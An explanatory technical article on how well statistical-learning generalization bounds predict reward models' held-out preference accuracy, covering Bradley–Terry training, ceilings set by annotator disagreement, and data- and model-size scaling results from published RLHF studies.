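# Generalization bounds for reward models compared with observed held-out preference accuracy

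## Reward models, preference labels and what a generalization bound promises

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single numerical score to an output of an AI system, usually a language model's response to a prompt. It is trained on comparisons in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then use the score in place of the annotator's judgment. They may train the language model to produce responses that score highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, the score has to generalize, meaning it must agree with human preferences on responses that no annotator has compared.

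A generalization bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that caps a model's error on new data. Experimenters measure that error directly, on comparisons held out from training. Theorists have mostly tested their bounds on image classifiers and language models, so each bound needs to be checked separately for how well it predicts the accuracy of reward models.

### From comparisons to scores

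Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In the typical construction, described in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a linear layer replaces the model's last layer and maps the network's internal state at the final token of the response to one number. This number is the reward r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The training comparisons can come from public votes instead of paid annotators. Wang and colleagues built about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, by pairing two answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as preferred.

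A comparison contains a winner and no score, so training needs a rule that turns scores into predictions about winners. The default, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to lower the log-loss, which is the average of −log P over the observed labels, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The loss on a comparison is 0.31 nats if the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 nats if it trails by one point. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, on every comparison.

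Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any predicted probability, so a raw score of 4.2 means nothing by itself and evaluation has to rely on comparisons.

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. The size of the score difference doesn't matter. A pair ranked correctly by 0.01 points counts the same toward accuracy as one ranked correctly by 5 points, although the log-loss is 0.69 nats for the first and 0.007 for the second.

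The Bradley–Terry model makes strong assumptions about people's preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: transitive preferences, a single scalar reward behind them, a probability that depends only on the difference in reward, and independence between pairs, with no effects of individual annotators. These conditions often fail in practice. If a pool of annotators prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can order all three pairs correctly. The general-purpose bounds described below still hold when preferences are intransitive, because they assume nothing about how a label arises, but intransitivity limits how accurate any scalar score can be.

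### The parts of the error

The loss of a trained reward model h on a single comparison is either the log-loss or an error that equals 1 when the model orders the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. The population risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new comparison from the same source as the training data. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss over the n training comparisons. The generalization gap is R(h) − R̂(h), and the excess risk is R(h) minus the lowest population risk that any predictor could reach.

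We cannot compute R(h) exactly because we don't know the source distribution, but we can use a sample to draw conclusions about R(h) if the examples are independent draws from that distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the standard setting. Preference data may not satisfy it, because a few annotators may label thousands of comparisons each and one prompt may supply several pairs. As a result, 100,000 comparisons can carry less information than 100,000 independent draws.

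Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, split the test error of a language model in a way that carries over to reward models:

test error = irreducible error + approximation gap + generalization gap.

Irreducible error is the error that would remain even if a predictor matched the true process behind the labels. With human comparisons, it comes from disagreement among annotators, and it limits the accuracy any model can reach. The approximation gap is the model's training error minus the irreducible error, and the generalization gap is its error on new data minus its training error.

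Two reward models can be equally good for a user even if their approximation and generalization gaps are very different. In a hypothetical example, annotator disagreement makes 25% error unavoidable. One model has a training error of 27% and a test error of 31%, so its approximation gap is 2 points and its generalization gap is 4 points. Another model has memorized most of the noisy labels, and its training error is only 5%. Its approximation gap is minus 20 points and its generalization gap is 26 points, which gives the same test error of 31%.

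Most generalization bounds address only the generalization gap, so a small bound does not imply a low error. A rule that always scores the longer response higher is not fitted to data, so its accuracy on training and new comparisons will agree up to sampling noise, however poor that accuracy is. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the general point with a toy problem. An unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and a learner sees that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The identity function fits these values, and so does a cubic (in arithmetic modulo 19) that sends 0 to 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so any bound that depends only on family size is the same for both. Small families prevent overfitting, but learning theory provides no way to tell which small family contains a good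 answer. For a reward model, the developer largely makes that choice by picking a pretrained language model to start from.

### The simplest bound

The easiest bound to state covers any countable set of models. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives it in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every model h in the set satisfies

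R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ Δ √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2n) ).

- n is the number of training comparisons.
- Δ is the range of the loss. For pairwise error it is 1. Log-loss has no upper limit, so Finzi and colleagues first mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess in some small proportion α; with two possible outcomes the same device caps the loss at log(2/α).
- δ is the probability that the sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails, commonly 0.05.
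- P(h) is the prior, a weight that the analyst gives to each model before seeing the comparisons. The weights sum to at most 1.

The proof starts with one fixed model. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the gap exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). The analyst allots each model a share δP(h) of the total failure probability, sets exp(−2nε²) equal to that share and solves for ε. Since the shares add up to at most δ, the guarantee covers all models at once, including whichever one training selects. With M models of equal weight, log 1/P(h) equals log M, which gives the finite-class bound in textbooks such as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024).

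Wilson stresses that an analyst may use any prior, even one unrelated to how the model was trained, and that a bad choice only makes the bound loose. A convenient choice gives high weight to models with short descriptions. With this prior, log 1/P(h) is at most C log 2 + 2 log C, where C is the size in bits of a file from which one can reconstruct the model.

With 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, a reward model that can be described in 10,000 bits has a generalization gap in pairwise error of at most 19 percentage points. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the bound is about 62,000 percentage points, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 100.

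A bound like that is vacuous. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for any bound that implies a population loss no better than that of guessing labels at random. For comparisons, the threshold is 50% error, or a log-loss of 0.69 nats. With 100,000 comparisons and a training error of 25%, the description of the model has to fit into a little over 2 kilobytes for the error bound to stay below 50%.

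Describing a reward model briefly enough to get a useful bound may be feasible, because the description need not include the pretrained language model if the developer fixed it before collecting the comparisons. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this fact for a related kind of training, where the description only has to include the change to the parameters.

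The families of bounds differ mainly in the complexity term they use in place of log 1/P(h). Norm-based bounds use the norms of the network's weight matrices. PAC-Bayes bounds use the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between two distributions over models, one fixed in advance and the other chosen after training. Compression bounds use the number of bits needed to encode the trained model.

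*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) compares these families of bounds for deep networks. Norm-based bounds apply to an unmodified network but are generally vacuous. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds can guarantee better accuracy than guessing, but they place conditions on the model, so in practice they often cover a compressed or randomized version of the network the developer wanted to certify.

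### What a held-out set gives for free

If a developer only wants to know how accurate a reward model is, it is much easier to keep m comparisons out of training and count the model's errors on them. Because the model is fixed before it is tested, Hoeffding's inequality applies to that single model and no prior is needed. In Langford's two-sided version, the true error lies within √(log(2/δ) / (2m)) of the observed error with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 held-out comparisons and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.9 percentage points, and it does not depend on the size of the network. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution narrows the margin to about 1.3 points when accuracy is near 70%.

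To match 1.9 points with the countable-class bound and 100,000 training comparisons, the trained model would need a description of about 100 bits.

The held-out guarantee holds for a model chosen without looking at the test set. If a developer tries 1,000 reward models on the same 5,000 comparisons and keeps the best, the allowance has to cover all of them and grows to about 3.3 points. The guarantee, like bounds computed from training data, also holds only for comparisons from the same source as the data used to compute it. Once a developer optimizes a language model against the learned score, its responses become less like those in the original data, so some experiments treat the score as a proxy and check it against a separate "gold" reward.

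*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) repeats the traditional complaint that test-set bounds, though tight, use up data that could have improved the model. It describes training-set bounds, which use every example for both training and computing the bound, as generally loose. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) compared the two approaches on language models that classify responses as safe or unsafe, a task closely related to reward modeling. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and compared the resulting guarantee with a PAC-Bayes bound computed on all of it. When they held out very little, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter, by as much as 27 points on a dataset of 792 examples. The test-set guarantee became tighter at around 10% held out on the two smallest datasets, and at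 1% on a dataset of about 29,000 examples. On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, the two stayed within 3 points of each other.

Preference datasets vary a good deal in size. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. Holding out 5,000 would leave only 2,000 for training in the smallest set, but would remove less than 1% of the largest. A training-set bound therefore has a real advantage for certifying accuracy only where labels are scarce.

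### Level, slope and direction

The better reason to want a bound is that a test set doesn't explain why a model generalizes. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, observes that a held-out guarantee only says a model does well on unseen data because it did well on other unseen data. Gastpar and colleagues call it a post hoc measurement, and contrast it with a theory that predicts how learning algorithms behave under many conditions. Lamb and colleagues give an example from their own experiments, in which two models with the same held-out error receive the same guarantee even if one has a description a thousand times longer. A bound computed from training data can in principle be used to predict how much additional labels or a larger model would help before anyone pays for them, and it needs to do this to be worth using.

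Three tests show whether it does.

A bound on a reward model's error should be close to the measured error, and at minimum below 50%, the error rate of random guessing. A bound of 45% on a model with a measured error of 30% is non-vacuous but of little use for choosing between models that differ by two points. Gastpar and colleagues proved that when a class of models is flexible enough to fit any labels on at least twice as many examples as the training set contains, no estimate based only on the training data and the trained model can stay within about 12 points of the true error for every learning algorithm and every data source. A tight bound for a large reward model must therefore assume something about the preferences or the training procedure.

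A bound can be judged by its slope, the rate at which it shrinks as data or model size grows. In the countable-class bound, four times as many comparisons halve the permitted gap if the model's description length stays the same. This rate should be compared with how fast the measured gap or the excess risk shrinks, because the total error includes an irreducible part that does not shrink. Nagarajan considers dependence on training-set size the most telling check of this kind, because a bound that gets it wrong seems more deeply flawed than one that misses small effects of other training choices.

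The weakest demand on a bound is that it move in the same direction as the measured error when a developer changes something. Some well-known bounds fail to do this. The classical bound that grows with the square root of the number of parameters per training example gets worse as networks get larger, while larger networks often generalize better. Bazinet and colleagues note that norm-based bounds sometimes correlate negatively with generalization. By contrast, *Requential Coding* (2026) reports compression-based bounds for language models that improve along with the true test loss as model size increases and the amount of data stays constant.

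Wang and colleagues found that more data and larger models steadily lowered reward models' log-loss on test sets of deliberately flawed responses, but they saw no such trend on test sets of subjective preferences. A bound that improves with scale would match the direction of the trend on the flawed responses, but there is no trend on the subjective preferences to compare it with.

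## Held-out accuracy on human labels and the limit set by disagreement

A reward model with a held-out accuracy of 72% could be close to the best possible or well below it, depending on how often people disagree about the same pairs. When annotators split evenly over two responses, no model can predict the next annotator's choice better than a coin flip. The accuracy ceiling, or Bayes accuracy, is the highest pairwise accuracy any predictor could reach on a given source of labels. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they often compare a model's accuracy with annotator agreement, the probability that two annotators choose the same response.

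### Accuracy and agreement in the early studies

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers marked their confidence that one summary was better on a nine-point scale. Most comparisons had one label, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. To compute agreement, the researchers used only which summary each labeler preferred and left out comparisons where either labeler was indifferent. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training corpus.

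The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters in "Learning to summarize from human feedback" predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. On pairs of summaries from a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the reward model agreed with a labeler 70.8% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. On summaries of news articles, which its training comparisons didn't include, the figures were 66.5% and 66.9%. Both summaries in each pair came from the same language model, so the reward model couldn't reach this accuracy by detecting which summary came from a stronger model.

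Smaller reward models were less accurate. In a replication on the same data, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports 64.8% accuracy for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Stiennon and colleagues had found between 57.4% and 67.5% at that size, depending on the test set.

OpenAI's next study, which produced the InstructGPT models, covered a much wider range of tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank 4 to 9 responses per prompt. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points).

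The team also split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers who had contributed training data and 69.6% for those who had not. Standard generalization bounds don't cover this 2.8-point drop because they don't allow for a change of annotators.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement on open-ended dialogue, where Anthropic researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The paper's main dataset has about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. On about 320 test examples, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative because the model's accuracy on it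 was several points lower than on the full test set.

### What agreement implies about the ceiling

These figures do not show that the best models had reached the limit, because a comparison between two annotators contains the noise of both, while a comparison between a model and an annotator contains the noise of only one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the mistaken reading in widely cited papers, university lectures and textbook authors' slides.

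For a given pair, let η be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. Two annotators who answer independently both choose the first with probability η² and both choose the second with probability (1 − η)². Averaged over pairs, agreement is

a = E[η² + (1 − η)²].

The best predictor always picks the response that more annotators would choose, so the ceiling is

c = E[max(η, 1 − η)].

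If M is max(η, 1 − η), which lies between ½ and 1, then the agreement on one pair is M² + (1 − M)². Since 1 − M is at most M, this is at most M² + M(1 − M) = M, so agreement is never higher than the ceiling.

For the upper limit, rewrite the agreement on one pair as (1 + (2M − 1)²)/2. It follows that E[(2M − 1)²] = 2a − 1. The mean of a quantity cannot exceed the square root of its mean square, so E[2M − 1] is at most √(2a − 1). Together the two steps give

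a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the ceiling on held-out accuracy is between 73% and 84%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. The ceiling is 73% if people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. It is 84% if people split 84 to 16 on every pair.

The table applies the inequality to the OpenAI figures.

| Comparisons | Two labelers agree | Reward model accuracy | Implied ceiling |
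|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues: Reddit summaries by a 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 69–80% |
| Same study: Reddit summaries by a 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 71–82% |
| Same study: Reddit summaries by a 6.7B model after RLHF | 60.4% | 62.3% | 60–73% |
| Same study: news summaries | 66.9% | 66.5% | 67–79% |
| Ouyang and colleagues: varied instructions, familiar labelers | 72.6% | 72.4% | 73–84% |

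In every row, the reward model could be close to its ceiling or roughly 10 to 13 points below it. A plateau near the agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a model has nothing left to learn, and neither does the lack of a scaling trend on subjective preferences in *WorldPM*.

The summarization data weakly suggest that the reward model's accuracy was below the limit set by labeler disagreement. On the three Reddit sets, the vote of several other labelers predicted an individual labeler's choice 74.4%, 73.1% and 66.0% of the time, and the reward model was between 3 and 4 percentage points less accurate on each set. A panel's vote can't exceed the limit on average, so the limit was probably higher than the model's accuracy, but each of the three gaps is small enough to be due to sampling error.

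Richie and colleagues showed by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labeled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single variable, and the researchers trained a logistic regression on their labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, and the model's kappa with them averaged 0.35. For balanced labels, the inequality above implies that a perfect model's kappa lies between the annotators' kappa and its square root, here 0.40. The model's kappa also exceeded the annotators' in many settings where the annotators used different thresholds, but it was lower when the model lacked a variable that strongly influenced the annotators. Richie and colleagues also cite six papers describing 20 language-processing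 systems that had outperformed the agreement between their annotators.

Agreement constrains the lowest possible log-loss more tightly than it constrains the accuracy ceiling. At 73% agreement, the lowest possible log-loss is between 0.37 and 0.44 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Of the two extreme cases, the one in which every pair splits people 84 to 16 has the higher accuracy ceiling but also the higher minimum log-loss.

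Agreement between annotators does not show whether the majority is right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) relates this agreement to the annotators' accuracy against an oracle's label, which cannot be observed. If one response in each pair really is better, and every annotator finds it with the same probability, then 73% agreement means that each annotator is right 84% of the time. A reward model that always chose the better response would therefore score only 84% on held-out labels.

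### Estimating the ceiling from repeated labels

More labels per pair can narrow the range. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the lowest possible error from label probabilities, without training a model or looking at the inputs. If the label probability η is known exactly for each of n pairs, the average of min(η, 1 − η) is an unbiased estimate of that error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within √(log(2/δ) / (8n)) of the true value, which is about one percentage point for 5,000 pairs at 95% confidence.

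An analyst has to replace η with the share of votes among k annotators. Random variation in that share makes people look more decided than they are. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved that this error estimate is on average too low, or at best exact, which makes the ceiling look too high. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/k on lopsided pairs but may shrink only as 1/√k on nearly even ones. For a two-class version of a standard image dataset, with about 50 labels per image and very little ambiguity, they could show that the bias was at most 0.3 percentage points.

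Preference datasets rarely have more than five labels per pair. With one label, the method always gives a ceiling of 100%. With two or three, it gives (1 + a)/2 on average. When agreement is 73%, that average is 86.5%, which is worse than simply using the inequality's upper limit of 84%.

The panel comparison in the summarization study instead underestimates the ceiling, because a vote among a few people sometimes misses the more popular answer. Running both methods gives a lower and an upper estimate. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides the annotators of each item into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for scoring models. The procedure treats a model score above the estimated ceiling as a sign of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched protocols, and never as superhuman performance.

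A reward model's own probabilities cannot replace repeated labels for estimating the accuracy ceiling, even if the model is calibrated, meaning that responses it favors with 70% probability win 70% of the time. Anthropic's helpfulness-only models were very well calibrated. If p is a calibrated model's probability for the first response, the average of max(p, 1 − p) is that model's own accuracy, so a ceiling computed this way would always equal the score the model already has. Ushio and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that gives every item the same probability, which can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between items.

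### How the choice of labels moves the ceiling

Taking a majority vote reduces label noise. In the summarization study, using the most common of three labels raised labelers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting also changes what the reward model has to predict, and therefore its maximum accuracy. If two individuals agree 73% of the time, the ceiling for predicting a three-person majority is between 73% and 93%. It is 73% if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which labelers split evenly, because voting doesn't make those labels more predictable, and 93% if labelers split 84 to 16 on every pair.

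Some experiments train on individual labels and test on the majority vote. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from experts and two from crowdworkers. It trains on one randomly chosen label per pair. Because the test labels are majority votes, agreement between two individuals would be the wrong comparison for its test accuracy.

Filtering has an even larger effect. The reward-model benchmark *RMB* (2024) had annotator agreement of 70% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. Its "golden set" for validating AI judges was built from cases on which all three annotators agreed. At 73% agreement, such a filter would keep about 60% of pairs and raise the accuracy ceiling to between 89% and 99%. A judge's accuracy on the pairs kept is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

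High agreement in a published dataset can come from filtering the labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) collected three to five labels per sample on a six-point scale. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89 over 40,476 samples, computed after they kept the three labels closest to each other and removed samples where those three differed by more than two points. With only two options, at least three of five random labels would always match, so this selection would turn random answers into perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but 0.89 still overstates how much two new annotators would agree.

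How ties are handled also affects the accuracy ceiling. Nvidia's team excluded samples with an average preference of zero from reward-model training, and Anthropic's team dropped comparisons with the weakest degree of preference. Removing near-even pairs raises both agreement and the ceiling. Keeping ties and counting them as errors lowers the ceiling, because a model that always picks a winner gets every tie wrong.

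In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Weak preferences were less stable. The rate was 58.6% where participants had first called one response slightly better, compared with 73.9% where they had called it much better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences. If the two sessions count as independent answers, even a reward model tailored to one person would have an accuracy ceiling between 68% and 80%. With 75 comparisons, the 68.0% figure is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction.

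Agreement also depends on how the labels are collected. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% for a single overall judgment. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) rewrote its instructions after pilot rounds and raised unanimous agreement on whether a response was correct from 61% to 75%. In the summarization study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons with each other. A better labeling procedure would therefore remove some of the error that a bound treats as irreducible.

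The inequality holds even if annotators differ systematically, as long as both annotators are drawn at random from the same pool and η is the pool's average. Its ceiling then applies to a model that doesn't know who is answering. Suppose half the annotators always prefer the longer response and half the shorter. Such a model can't beat 50% on their pooled labels, but one that knew who was answering and which length they preferred would score 100%.

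Agreement between two separate groups provides less information about the highest achievable accuracy than agreement within one group. Anthropic's crowdworkers could have agreed with each other on every pair and still differed from the researchers on 37% of them. The 63% agreement between the two groups therefore implies that the highest achievable accuracy on crowdworkers' labels is at least 63%, but it sets no upper limit.

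*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the expert and crowdworker labels in MultiPref. The two groups disagree substantially about individual pairs, yet they rank the dataset's six language models in the same order. Much of that stability comes from the small number of models, because the same level of disagreement would reorder a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86. Such analyses are rare because few preference datasets keep the labels of individual annotators.

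Intransitive preferences further reduce the maximum accuracy of reward models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, where two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A predictor that treats each pair separately can reach 67% accuracy. A reward model can match the majority on only two of the three pairs, so its best accuracy is 56%, which happens to equal the agreement rate in this example.

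### Labels without disagreement

The limit that disagreement between labelers sets on accuracy is known for some tests, but not for the human part of LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. That part has 16,038 comparisons from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses. On the subset of hard prompts, the best reward model reached 66.6%, the best combination of language-model judges reached 68.6%, and a baseline based only on verbosity reached 59.8%. Each pair has only one vote, so we can't calculate how often voters agree or tell how far 66.6% is from the limit.

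The other part has 2,555 prompts, with 32 responses each, covering mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. An answer key or an automatic test, not an annotator, decides whether each response is correct, so η is always 0 or 1 and the ceiling is 100%, apart from mistakes in the keys and tests. The reward model that led on human votes also led here, with an average of 69%. It scored 79% on the mathematics problems in MATH and 59% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Its average is similar to its score on human votes, but here nearly all of the missing 31 points are the model's own errors.

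The gap between reward models and people is wider for video. For *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 pairs by making one aspect of a generated video worse. For example, they shuffled six segments of a clip or held frames to make the motion stutter. The unaltered video is labeled as the better one, so human raters only confirmed that the change was visible, on 45 pairs for each of eight kinds of change.

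Human raters picked the intended video in 347 of 360 cases (96.4%), while the best of nine reward models averaged 73.3%. On shuffled clips, that model scored 60.8%, and six of the nine were at or below chance. The raters got all 45 shuffled pairs right, so their true rate could be as low as about 94%, which is still far above that model's score. A few models also lost points because the benchmark counts ties as errors, and one model tied on 61% of pairs.

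These pairs differ from the reward models' training data, so the shortfall is partly a failure to transfer. The study also suggests that ordinary held-out accuracy hid the weakness because many labels can be predicted just from which generators made the two clips. This information alone predicts 74.1% of the labels on GenAI-Bench, an established benchmark of human preferences between videos.

### Where the ceiling appears in the bounds

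Bounds that use only the training data contain no term for the accuracy ceiling set by annotator disagreement. In the countable-class bound, and in the standard norm-based, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, disagreement affects the result only by raising the training error of a model that hasn't memorized its labels. Still, no valid bound on expected error can be lower than one minus the ceiling. At 73% agreement that minimum is between 16% and 27%, so an informative bound must fall between that minimum and 50%.

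Other results include the ceiling but do not predict how much annotators will disagree. The decomposition by Finzi and colleagues has a term for irreducible error. Convergence-rate theorems bound excess risk, which is the loss above the best achievable. Dong and colleagues also measure loss relative to the Bayes-optimal value, and they divide the excess into loss from information that the model's internal representation discards and error from fitting one score to inconsistent preferences. The noise conditions behind some faster rates do assume that annotators are almost evenly split on few pairs.

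This makes it hard to test a theorem about excess risk against human labels. The agreement rate is consistent with an excess error of anywhere from 0.2 to 11 points for the InstructGPT reward model on familiar labelers. The rate at which excess error falls with more data is also uncertain. Suppose that four times as much data lowers a model's error from 31% to 29%. If the irreducible error is 27%, the excess has halved, as a 1/√n rate predicts. If it is 16%, the excess has fallen by only 13%, which is evidence against the theorem.

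## How held-out loss and accuracy change with data and model size

Researchers can measure how fast reward models approach the accuracy ceiling without knowing what the ceiling is. In a sweep, they train reward models on several amounts of data, or train several sizes of model on the same data, and test them all on the same held-out comparisons. The ceiling is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the differences in their accuracy.

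### The early sweeps

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their summary comparisons. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8 points. Over the whole range, that is roughly 3 points from data and 11 from model size.

A constant gain per doubling is called a log-linear trend. Accuracy can't follow one indefinitely, because the labelers' 72% agreement implies a ceiling of at most 83%. At 1.1 points per doubling, a model with 70% accuracy would reach 83% after about 12 more doublings, at about 265 million comparisons. The curve must flatten before then, but a sweep covering three doublings can't show where.

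Anthropic's first sweep of model sizes, reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), compared two ways of learning from pairs of responses, using models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One method trained reward models. The other trained models only to imitate the better response in each pair, then ranked responses by the probability these models assigned them. On tasks where quality is a matter of degree, including the summary comparisons, the reward models were more accurate and often improved faster with size. On tasks with a simple right answer, the two methods did about equally well.

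The same study tested how much a model can learn from very few comparisons. Before fine-tuning, the team trained some reward models on millions of pairs built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits. With only 500 comparisons for fine-tuning, this pre-training clearly raised accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still benefited, but less. The countable-class bound allows for this effect, because pre-training can change the prior, but it does not explain why the benefit appeared only in larger models.

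*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used the same range of sizes on dialogue and found that accuracy rose roughly log-linearly with both data and model size. The trends were somewhat cleaner for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the mixture. The paper found more complex patterns on OpenAI's summary comparisons, even though Stiennon and colleagues had described the same data with two simple rates. Anthropic's data curves come from single training runs in which each model saw every comparison once. Anthropic used a model's accuracy partway through its run to estimate the accuracy of a model trained on less data.

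### A threshold at about 2,000 comparisons

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, removed annotator disagreement by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the annotator. They always labeled the response it scored higher as preferred, so the highest possible accuracy was 100%. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held out 10% of them, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of the rest.

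With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, held-out loss was barely better than chance at every model size. Above that number, all the models improved with more data. Larger models generally improved faster, but they did not need substantially less data to start improving.

Gao and colleagues tested whether too few training steps could explain the results on small datasets by training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one. The extra passes made no difference to the gold reward that optimization achieved, while four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. They caution that a threshold independent of model size contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and could be an artifact of their setup. They left out two models with fewer than 3 million parameters, whose accuracy had stayed near chance.

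The figure of 2,000 probably depends on the task and the starting model, since pre-training on forum data already made a difference at 500 comparisons in Anthropic's study. In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge model that relies on explicit written criteria improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples, then changed little up to 20,000. *CDRRM* attributes the early plateau to the criteria, which make the judge's task easier to learn.

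The countable-class bound also has a threshold, since it is vacuous until n is large enough relative to the model's description length. That threshold would fall at 2,000 comparisons for every model in Gao and colleagues' sweep only if the trained models had about the same description length, from 3 million parameters to 3 billion. Description lengths based on parameter count vary too much for this, but describing only what fine-tuning changed might give similar lengths.

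### Fifteen million forum comparisons

In *WorldPM*, the largest sweep described here, Wang and colleagues trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. They measured log-loss on 12 test sets of three kinds throughout training.

| Test sets | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately flawed responses (3 sets) | Power-law fall | Power-law fall | Power-law fall |
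| Right and wrong answers (6 sets) | No improvement | Weak fall on two sets, rising loss on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Preferences of people or GPT-4 (3 sets) | No fall | No fall | No fall |

In a power law, each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor, so loss plotted against data is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Some tests used flawed responses that contained inserted factual errors, or were well written but off-topic or incomplete. Others used right and wrong answers in coding, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. More forum data made the 7-billion-parameter model worse and the 72-billion-parameter model better on two of the harder sets, a coding test and the science questions in GPQA. A theory that assigns one rate to each dataset can't describe this, because the sign of the slope depends on model size.

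The three sets of subjective preferences came from Chatbot Arena users' votes, expert labels in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4's judgments. Loss on these sets quickly leveled off or rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model differed clearly from the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, which did not differ notably from each other.

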